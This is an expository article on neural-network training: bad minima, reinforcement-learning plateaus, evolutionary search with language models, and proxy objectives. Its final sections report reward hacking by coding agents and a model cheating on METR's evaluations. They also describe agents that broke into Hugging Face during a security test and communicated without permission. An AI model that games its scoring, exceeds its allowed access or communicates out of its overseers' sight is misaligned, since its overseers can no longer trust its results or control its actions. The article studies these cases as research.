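Bad minima do exist, even in very simple networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The training data came from another network of the same form and size, so a perfect solution existed. They proved that bad local minima can still exist when k is between 6 and 20. In their experiments, gradient descent was likely to end in one, and more likely as k increased.

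A few extra units made these minima much rarer. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proved that adding two units turns several infinite families of such minima into saddles without creating new spurious minima. For one family, one extra unit is enough. In this setting, overparameterisation helps with far fewer extra units than the general proofs require.

Training can still get stuck, however wide the network is. Suppose a ReLU unit computes max(0, x − 10) and all its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output is always zero, even after small changes to its parameters, so its gradient is zero. If every unit in a layer is like this, the whole network gives the same output for any input, and training can't improve the layers that would have to change. Frye recounts that researchers once thought they had proved that large enough networks with smooth units have no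 bad minima. The proof was wrong, and later work found bad minima in networks of any width for a broad range of unit types.

These results are compatible with successful training because gradient descent visits only a small part of the landscape. Careful starting values keep most units active, and some designs, such as skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, also make the landscape smoother. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of the valleys in a slice of the loss landscape and found that skip connections reduced the measured depth about 40-fold in an image-recognition network. The exact factor is very uncertain because the results for networks without skip connections varied widely between runs.

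The amount of data can also determine whether bad minima are a problem. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, studied the task of recovering a hidden list of numbers from measurements without their plus or minus signs. With few measurements, gradient descent usually ends in a bad minimum. With more, the typical bad minimum gains a downward direction that points towards the answer, and so becomes a saddle. In simulations with 512 unknowns, gradient descent began to succeed at about the amount of data where the theory predicted this change. The calculation rules out all other bad minima only with even more data, so training can work even if some remain.

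Failures are also common among physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations from physics by minimizing a loss that measures how badly their output violates the equation. In 2021, Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained such networks on an equation for a wave that moves at constant speed without changing shape. The networks solved it for slow waves but failed almost completely for fast ones. When the team trained the same kind of network on a slow wave first and then gradually raised the speed, the errors were much smaller. This showed that the network could represent a good solution, even though ordinary training from a random start didn't find it.

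In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) challenge the idea that these networks have unusually rough landscapes. On two test problems, they found the loss was smooth and close to convex near the solution. But this doesn't show that training can get there from a distant start. They also built the boundary conditions, such as a fixed value at each end of a rod, into the network. Many physics-informed networks learn these conditions through extra terms in the loss, and the terms can improve at very different rates.

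Some of these failures may be due to slow learning. When J is roughly constant, each pattern of errors shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is now the eigenvalue for that pattern. With η = 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 falls to 1% of its original size in 44 steps, while one with λ = 0.0001 takes about 460,000. Networks tend to learn rapid oscillations much more slowly than gradual changes, so training can end long before the network has learned the oscillations.

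### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains well from random weights may train badly from weights left by earlier training. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called loss of plasticity, by training one image-recognition network on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two new categories of image apart. The network's accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model's.

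The later tasks weren't harder, so the problem lay in the parameters the network had when it started them. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, the parameters grew large, and the remaining units became less varied. The team largely prevented the decline by regularly giving new random parameters to a small share of the units that contributed least. This also kept supplying the small differences that help a network leave saddles.

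Loss of plasticity is a strong example of path dependence. A new task has the same loss landscape for a fresh network as for an old one, but the old network starts where gradients are small or zero. Loss of plasticity also matters in reinforcement learning, where a network's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

### What is known about large language models

It is harder to tell how close large language models come to their best possible loss. Developers usually train them on more words than they have parameters, so the overparameterisation argument doesn't apply directly. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is well above zero and has to be estimated.

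Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), they fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Of this, 0.08 comes from the limited size of the model, 0.16 from the limited data, and 1.69 from the estimated unpredictability of text. If training runs often ended in minima of very different quality, their losses would scatter widely around the formula's curve instead of following it closely. But the 1.69 would also include any shortfall common to every run, so the formula can't show that no better solution exists.

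Another test is whether better training methods help. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared about ten optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), carefully tuning each one. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard method, for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If AdamW were often stuck in bad minima, we might expect a different method to do much better. However, all these optimisers follow the gradient downhill, so they could all get stuck in the same minima.

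Direct measurements of language models' loss landscapes are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 25 snapshots from five training runs of BERT, an early language model. In one run, plots of the landscape became smoother between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, although a standard measure of curvature increased. Each plot covered a grid of only 121 points in two directions, while BERT has more than 100 million parameters, so the plots could easily have missed both bad minima and ways around them.

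### Low training loss and performance on new data

A network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still be useless on new data. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard cite experiments in which networks learned to classify randomly labelled images with no errors on the training set. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images, so these networks had memorised the answers.

The same thing can happen to a lesser degree with correct labels. Chen and colleagues trained one network on only 1,000 photographs, with none of the usual measures against memorisation. It classified all of them correctly but only 55% of new photographs. Another network, trained on the full set with those measures, classified fewer of its training photographs correctly (98.6%) but more of the new ones (87.9%).

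Searching harder for a low training loss can therefore make a network worse on new data. Choromanska and colleagues argued that the global minimum often fits accidental details of the training data, so it isn't worth seeking. Yu and Morozov's quasi-Newton method reached a lower training loss than stochastic gradient descent, but in three of their four network types its loss on new data rose sharply as training continued. Engineers often test the network on separate data during training and keep the version that does best on that data, even if later versions have a lower training loss.

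## Where trial-and-error training stalls and how evolutionary search helps

In most of the training described so far, each example comes with the right answer, so the gradient always points towards making that answer more likely. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score called a reward. For a maths problem, the reward may be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model learns only from its own attempts, so if none succeeds, training can stall even when there is no local optimum nearby.

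### Learning only from attempts

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the answer y to the problem x, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The gradient of the average reward J is

∇J(θ) = average of (r(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

where the average is over answers that the model itself produces. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The baseline b is often the average reward in a group of attempts at the same problem. A step along this gradient makes attempts that beat the baseline more likely and the others less likely.

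Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples a group of 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, every reward is zero, so the baseline is also zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

A model with a single parameter z shows how this differs from supervised training, which supplies the right answer. The model gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Supervised training increases log p, whose slope is 1 − p. Reinforcement learning increases p itself, whose slope is p(1 − p). At p = 1/10,000, the first slope is about 1 and the second about 0.0001. With a learning rate of 0.1, supervised training raises p to one half in about 100 steps, while reinforcement learning needs about 100,000, even with the exact slope. The slope always points towards the right answer,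 so the model is on a plateau, not in a local optimum.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes it takes to get off such a plateau. They trained small language models on nine million simple puzzle games. In most games a key opens a chest, though it sometimes fails by chance. In a few, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Those runs made the switch even rarer, because the key still worked most of the time and earned rewards.

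The best predictor of whether a run learned the winning switch was the number of groups of attempts expected to contain it at least once. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. If the threshold of 35 also held for the problem with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, training would need about 5,500 groups of 64, or 350,000 attempts. This estimate is rough because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold varied with learning rate and model size.

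Rewards for partial progress can make the plateau much easier to cross. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 chance comes from four steps in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the model earns something for completing the first step, 99.9% of groups of 64 contain a success to learn from. Once the model completes that step reliably, the second becomes just as easy to learn. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviours it almost never showed before. Developers can also start with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that without this, the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal.

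### How a model's attempts lose variety

Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model tries. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a problem and uses one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 1%. In a group of eight attempts, the first method appears at least once 57% of the time and the second 8% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the first method much more often, which makes it even more common, and the second may disappear.

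*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted the different openings among 16 answers to the same competition problem. The original model used 15.6 different openings on average. After reinforcement learning, it used 3.2 and usually began its answers with "Alright".

Researchers measure the effect on problem solving with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 70% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 35%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

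Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a milder version of this when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% of the total weight to 64%. More training on those problems could hardly improve the model, but it still narrowed the range of answers.

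The same team also tried putting most of the weight on problems with no successful attempts. They gave wrong answers a negative reward and didn't subtract the group's average, so a group of eight failures still pushed the model away from those answers. On a contest of 30 problems, pass@256 was 63.3% (19 problems), compared with 53.3% (16) for the original model and 46.7% (14) after a standard method. These differences amount to only a few problems, so the evidence is weak. Pushing the model away from wrong answers also gives it much less information than a success does, because it doesn't show which other answer is right.

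### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods mostly help models find solutions they could already produce. They tested models on maths, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of maths problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version.

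A model with enough attempts might guess the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind rare successes. In one set of 25 hard problems that the original model had answered, it reasoned correctly at least once on 24. Training a model on answers written by a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve. That fits the explanation above, because those answers contain solutions the model would rarely or never have tried.

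In *ProRL* (2025), published a month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disputed that conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt.

Progress still levelled off after about 3,000 steps. It resumed when Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, this raises the chance of at least one success from 0.16% to 5%. They argue that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning result from too few attempts.

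Most of the 2026 evidence on maths and science favours Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these wins, about five problems, held up. For the second version of ProRL, one of the 20 models, the whole gain on physics at its own length limit came from finishing more answers within that limit.

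Smaller experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training, but the original model solved every one within 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues had the original model write answers, but used the trained model's next word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained model solved 61.4%, so most of the gain is possible without the loss of variety that training caused.

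But some new abilities do appear. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training. Even more problems became unsolvable, so the gains weren't visible in the average. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls.

The two sides also rely on different tasks. Yang tested maths and physics, where the original models already knew a great deal, while ProRL's clearest successes were on unfamiliar puzzles. "Unsolvable" always means unsolved within some number of attempts, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. In the puzzle experiment, the switch to the hammer looked impossible to learn until the budget was four times larger. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that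 reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

### A genetic algorithm that follows the gradient

Engineers can also train a network with a genetic algorithm, which changes the network's parameters at random and keeps the changes that help, much as natural selection does. Many have assumed that this is hopeless for large networks, because random changes help so little when there are many parameters.

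Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analysed one of the simplest versions. A parent network produces M offspring, each with a small random change to every parameter. The best offspring replaces the parent if its loss is no higher, and otherwise the parent stays. The algorithm never calculates a gradient, but on average it follows one:

1. Split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it.
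2. If the mutation is small enough, only the part along the gradient changes the loss. Selection therefore favours offspring that moved downhill and ignores how far they moved sideways.
3. The sideways parts point in random directions, so over many runs they average to zero.

The average step is then

−cσ ∇L/‖∇L‖

where σ is the size of a mutation and c is a number that depends on M. This is gradient descent with a step length that doesn't depend on the steepness, plus noise from the sideways moves. With one offspring, c is about 0.4. With 100, progress per generation is about six times as fast but needs 100 times as many tests, so large populations make sense mainly when many tests can run at once.

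Whitelam ran the algorithm 480 times on a network with 241 parameters. The average loss closely followed that of gradient descent until the gradient became small compared with the mutations.

The sideways moves have a cost, because on a curved surface they tend to raise the loss. To limit the damage, the algorithm has to use smaller mutations, which slows it down. In a flat direction, a sideways move does no harm. Whitelam estimates that the algorithm needs about

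2π × (sum of all curvatures)/(largest curvature)

times as many steps as gradient descent. Measurements of many neural networks show a few strongly curved directions and a great many nearly flat ones, with the k-th largest curvature proportional to 1/k^a for some a between about 0.8 and 1.3. The table applies the formula to two sizes of network.

| Pattern of curvature | Slowdown with a million parameters | Slowdown with a billion parameters |
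|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction (a = 0) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| a = 0.8 | 470 | 2,000 |
| a = 1 | 90 | 130 |
| a = 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

The number of parameters hardly matters when the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes that the loss near the search is bowl-shaped, which is often untrue of real networks.

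If mutations are small, the algorithm can also get stuck in the same local minima as gradient descent, although its noise helps it leave saddle points. Its main advantage is that it needs only a score, so it works where engineers can't calculate or trust the gradient.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies use every offspring's score instead of keeping only the best one. Let ε_i be the random change that produces variant i, and R_i its score, measured relative to the average. The update for n variants is

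θ_new = θ_old + (α/(nσ)) × (R_1ε_1 + R_2ε_2 + … + R_nε_n)

where α sets the size of the step. The parameters move towards variants that did better than average and away from those that did worse. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that this could train networks to play video games.

Xin Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to eight billion parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), using only 30 variants per step. One task was to combine given numbers to reach a target. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 0.1% to 14.4% correct, while two standard reinforcement learning methods left it below 1%.

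One possible reason is that the two methods add randomness in different places. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a random choice at every word, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of perhaps a thousand choices earned it. An evolution strategy makes one random change to the parameters and then scores that variant on many problems. But it still needs some success, because if all 30 variants get the same score, the update is zero, as it is in reinforcement learning when every attempt in a group fails.

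The method also takes a lot of computing if each variant needs its own copy of billions of random numbers. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues reduced the amount by building each change from much smaller tables. For example, two lists of 4,096 random numbers are enough to generate a change to all 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters. Sarkar and colleagues report training up to about 100 times faster for models with a billion parameters and large populations.

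Tuning a model with evolution strategies may improve it on one task but make it worse at others. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tuned this way lost more of their earlier abilities than models tuned with reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding variety instead of progress

A genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy both favour whatever scores best now. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed a maze where this fails. A simulated robot has to reach a goal and is scored on how close it finishes. A robot that heads for the goal ends up in a dead end, with only a wall between it and the goal. The correct route first leads away from the goal.

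Suppose the dead end is 2 metres from the goal and the correct route starts 12 metres away. A robot that takes the first turn correctly scores worse than every robot in the dead end, so selection removes it. The correct route crosses a fitness valley, and small improvements don't get the robots out of the dead end.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, does not use the goal. It scores a robot by the average distance, in metres, between where it finishes and the nearest places other robots have reached. If 15 robots have finished within 10 centimetres of one another in the dead end, another robot that finishes there scores about 0.1. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corridor, 3 metres from any place already reached, scores at least 3. It becomes a parent, and some of its offspring go further down the corridor.

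In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal found it in 3 of 40. But novelty search works only if the number of possible behaviours is manageable. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could earn high novelty scores by wandering off into empty space, and only about one run in twenty reached the goal.

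MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015), combines variety with quality. Applied to the maze, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the maze into 100 squares, and let each square store one robot.
2. Pick a stored robot at random, mutate it and run it.
3. Find the square where the new robot finishes. Store it there if the square is empty or if it arrived faster than the robot already stored.
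4. Repeat from step 2.

Robots in the dead end now compete only with one another. A robot in the corridor keeps its place however far it is from the goal. If 40 squares are occupied, it becomes a parent about once every 40 rounds. The search can cross the low-scoring region by building on such robots.

The designers have to choose which differences count. This is easy in a maze but can be hard elsewhere. They also can't track many differences at once, because ten features with ten levels each would need ten billion squares.

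### Language models that propose the mutations

Google DeepMind combined a varied population with a language model in *FunSearch*, a system for improving short computer programs that it announced in December 2023, and in its more general successor *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve starts with a program that works and a test that scores it automatically. It then repeats these steps:

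1. It selects a parent program from its database, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The language model proposes edits, usually as blocks of code to replace.
4. The automatic test runs the new program and scores it. Cheap tests come first, so that bad programs don't use up much computing time.
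5. The program goes into the database if it earns a place. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with several separate populations, much like the partly isolated groups in Wright's theory.

The language model's parameters don't change. Improvements accumulate in the database of programs, and the best programs become examples in later prompts. When the team left out the database and asked the model to improve the original program every time, the results were worse.

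Random mutations work badly on programs because the parts depend on one another. Suppose a program stores its data in a list and would run faster with a different structure. Switching means changing the line that creates the list and five lines that use it. Any of the 62 ways to make only some of these six changes could crash the program. A search that changes one line at a time has to pass through five of these partly changed versions to reach the faster program.

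A language model can make all six changes in a single edit, so the search doesn't have to test the broken programs in between. The model gives the complete edit a reasonable probability because its training data includes similar changes by many programmers. If the six changes involved 30 words or symbols, each with 100 possibilities, random choice would produce the right combination once in 10^60 attempts. If the language model proposes it once in 1,000 attempts, a few thousand tests will probably find it.

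This moves the exploration problem but doesn't remove it, because an idea that the language model would propose only once in a billion attempts is still out of reach. The database helps by changing the prompt, since an unlikely idea may become likely once the prompt already contains half of it.

### What these systems have found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Methods with 46 already existed, but they work only when the entries are single numbers. AlphaEvolve's method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so it can be applied repeatedly to large matrices by splitting them into smaller blocks. After ten levels of splitting, it needs about 19% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method.

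| Problem | System | Best result before | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known cap set (points with no three in a line) in 8 dimensions | FunSearch | 496 | 512 |
| Multiplications for 4×4 complex tables | AlphaEvolve | 49 | 48 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | AlphaEvolve | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a unit square | AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | 2.635 |

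The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open maths problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small, which may mean that earlier results were already close to the best possible. Google also uses a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, which it reports frees an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Another program that AlphaEvolve found made part of the training of Google's language models 23% faster, which shortened total training time by 1%.

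*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a later system from the company Sakana AI, slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's circle packing after testing only about 150 programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) also trains the language model with reinforcement learning during the search, so that successful programs change what the model proposes next. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where lower is better, the method improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

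The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a program that writes software. A language model edits the program's own code, and the system scores each version on real programming tasks and keeps those that still work in an archive. The program's success rate on the tasks rose from 20% to 50%. Some ancestors of the best version scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

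### The need for an automatic score

All of these systems depend on a test that can score thousands of candidates quickly and correctly. A computer can check a multiplication method exactly, so it doesn't matter if most of the language model's proposals are wrong. Google tested the scheduling rule by replaying past workloads in a simulator, which is reliable only as long as future workloads are similar. A new drug may take years to test, and people may never agree on how to score a government policy, so neither is suitable for this kind of search without a reliable substitute for the real result.

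Random error in the score matters more as the search tests more candidates. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally fast, but each measurement has a typical random error of 1%. The apparent winner will look about 3% faster than the average. Engineers can correct this by measuring the best candidates again. Repeated measurement doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing, and a search that easily escapes local optima may also find programs that exploit that flaw.

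## Whether better search makes a flawed objective more dangerous

Escaping local optima helps only if a higher score means a better result. Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they optimise a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for it. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring highly on a proxy in a way its designers did not intend. The argument that better search makes this problem worse has three premises:

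1. Powerful optimisers are not reliably trapped at mediocre solutions.
2. What they optimise is a proxy objective.
3. Some of the highest-scoring solutions are ones the designers would reject.

If all three are true, a stronger search should find more of the solutions that designers would reject.

For the first premise to hold, a stronger search has to reach higher scores than a weaker one, but neither has to reach the global optimum. Solutions that score higher than those already in use also have to exist, as they do for many evolved designs. Gradient descent meets these conditions on most tasks, and AlphaEvolve met them on some open maths problems, but reinforcement learning meets them less reliably.

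The second premise is true of most AI training, but not all. AlphaEvolve's test of a multiplication method is exact, so the score and the goal are the same. There is no exact test of whether an answer is helpful, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways this can go wrong. The reward model can mispredict people's choices, and people can choose answers that only appear to be what they want. In one experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

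*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is completely safe from hacking only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true objective. Almost every real proxy fails this standard. But misranked behaviours do no harm unless the search reaches them, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

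### Choosing the best of many options

More search can help even when the objective is flawed. Suppose the true quality of each option follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test measures this quality with an independent random error that follows the same curve, and we pick the option with the highest score. With 100 options, the winner's score averages about 3.5 and its true quality about 1.8. With a million options, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4. The winner's score is about twice its true quality in both cases, but the larger search nearly doubles that quality.

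Gao and colleagues give the general rule for this case, when both averages are zero:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error)

The right-hand side always rises with the score. If all errors were like this, nobody would need to worry about searching too hard.

Now suppose that one option in 10,000 exploits a bug in the test. Such an option always scores 20, but its true quality is −10.

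| Options tested | Winner's average quality without the bug | Chance that an option exploits the bug | Winner's average quality with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% | −5.3 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | Almost 100% | −10 |

Someone who tried this method with 100 options would probably see no sign of trouble, but with 10,000 options it usually picks a terrible one.

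Large errors can ruin a search even if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose one option in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100, while quality still follows the bell curve. Among 10,000 options, the largest error is typically around 100, but the best true quality is only about 4. The option with the largest error nearly always wins, so the winner's quality averages about 0.03, hardly better than a random pick. With only 100 options, the winner's quality would average about 0.3.

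At the other extreme, if no error is larger than 0.5 in either direction, the winner is at most 1 point worse than the best option available. The third premise is therefore a claim about how often very large errors occur. Designers rarely know this in advance, because an ordinary check of a few hundred options is unlikely to include any extreme cases.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

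Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers it scored higher. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and used the large model to check whether the answers had really improved.

They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. In both cases, the true score R first rose and then fell:

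- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have shifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how much the answers improve at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation undoes the improvement.

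The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at about 150 answers and has lost all its improvement at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

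Errors that follow a bell curve can't explain why the true score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

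Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models, including a judge with 70 billion parameters, to find out how much additional data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true score each one reached as the number of answers increased to 8,192. That score rose roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The trend held even when about a third of the comparisons had the wrong label, but nobody has tested it with human judges or with reinforcement learning.

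Under the same theory, the KL divergence should grow in step with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons support a choice among about ten times as many answers. If the search grows faster than the data, the extra search does not improve the answers and may make them worse.

### Whether more capable models hack more

If the argument is right, more capable models should exploit a flawed score more. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared answer-writing models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was about the same. However, they tested only two sizes, and they note that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

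*SpecBench* (2026) compared how well coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, did on tests they could see and on hidden tests of the same specification. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though it never reached zero.

How often a model hacks its objective can depend more on its developer than on its ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one 13.9% of the time. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher hacking rates on problems with ambiguous instructions.

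These results count against the idea that stronger models always hack more, but they have another possible explanation. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so it has fewer reasons to cheat on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose one model solves 60% of the tasks and cheats on a fifth of the rest, which gives an overall cheating rate of 8%. A better model solves 90% and cheats on half of the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. The rate has fallen even though the better model is much more likely to cheat when it can't solve a task. If it solved only 30% of a harder set and still cheated on half of the rest, its overall rate would be 35%. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that hacking may only be moving to harder tasks.

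*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested frontier models on coding tasks that they solve only some of the time. Nearly every model tried to hack the score, although the researchers had strengthened the test environment against this. Attempts were rare on easy problems, and more of the models tried on harder ones. Since developers want to use new models on tasks that older ones couldn't do, the rate on hard tasks may matter more.

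### Evidence from frontier agents

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

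| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other test results, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects skill at beating the tests more than skill at the work. METR also cautions that cheating rates depend partly on the wording of prompts and instructions, not only on the model.

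In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in August that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's solutions, as early reports such as one in The Decoder had said. Around 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

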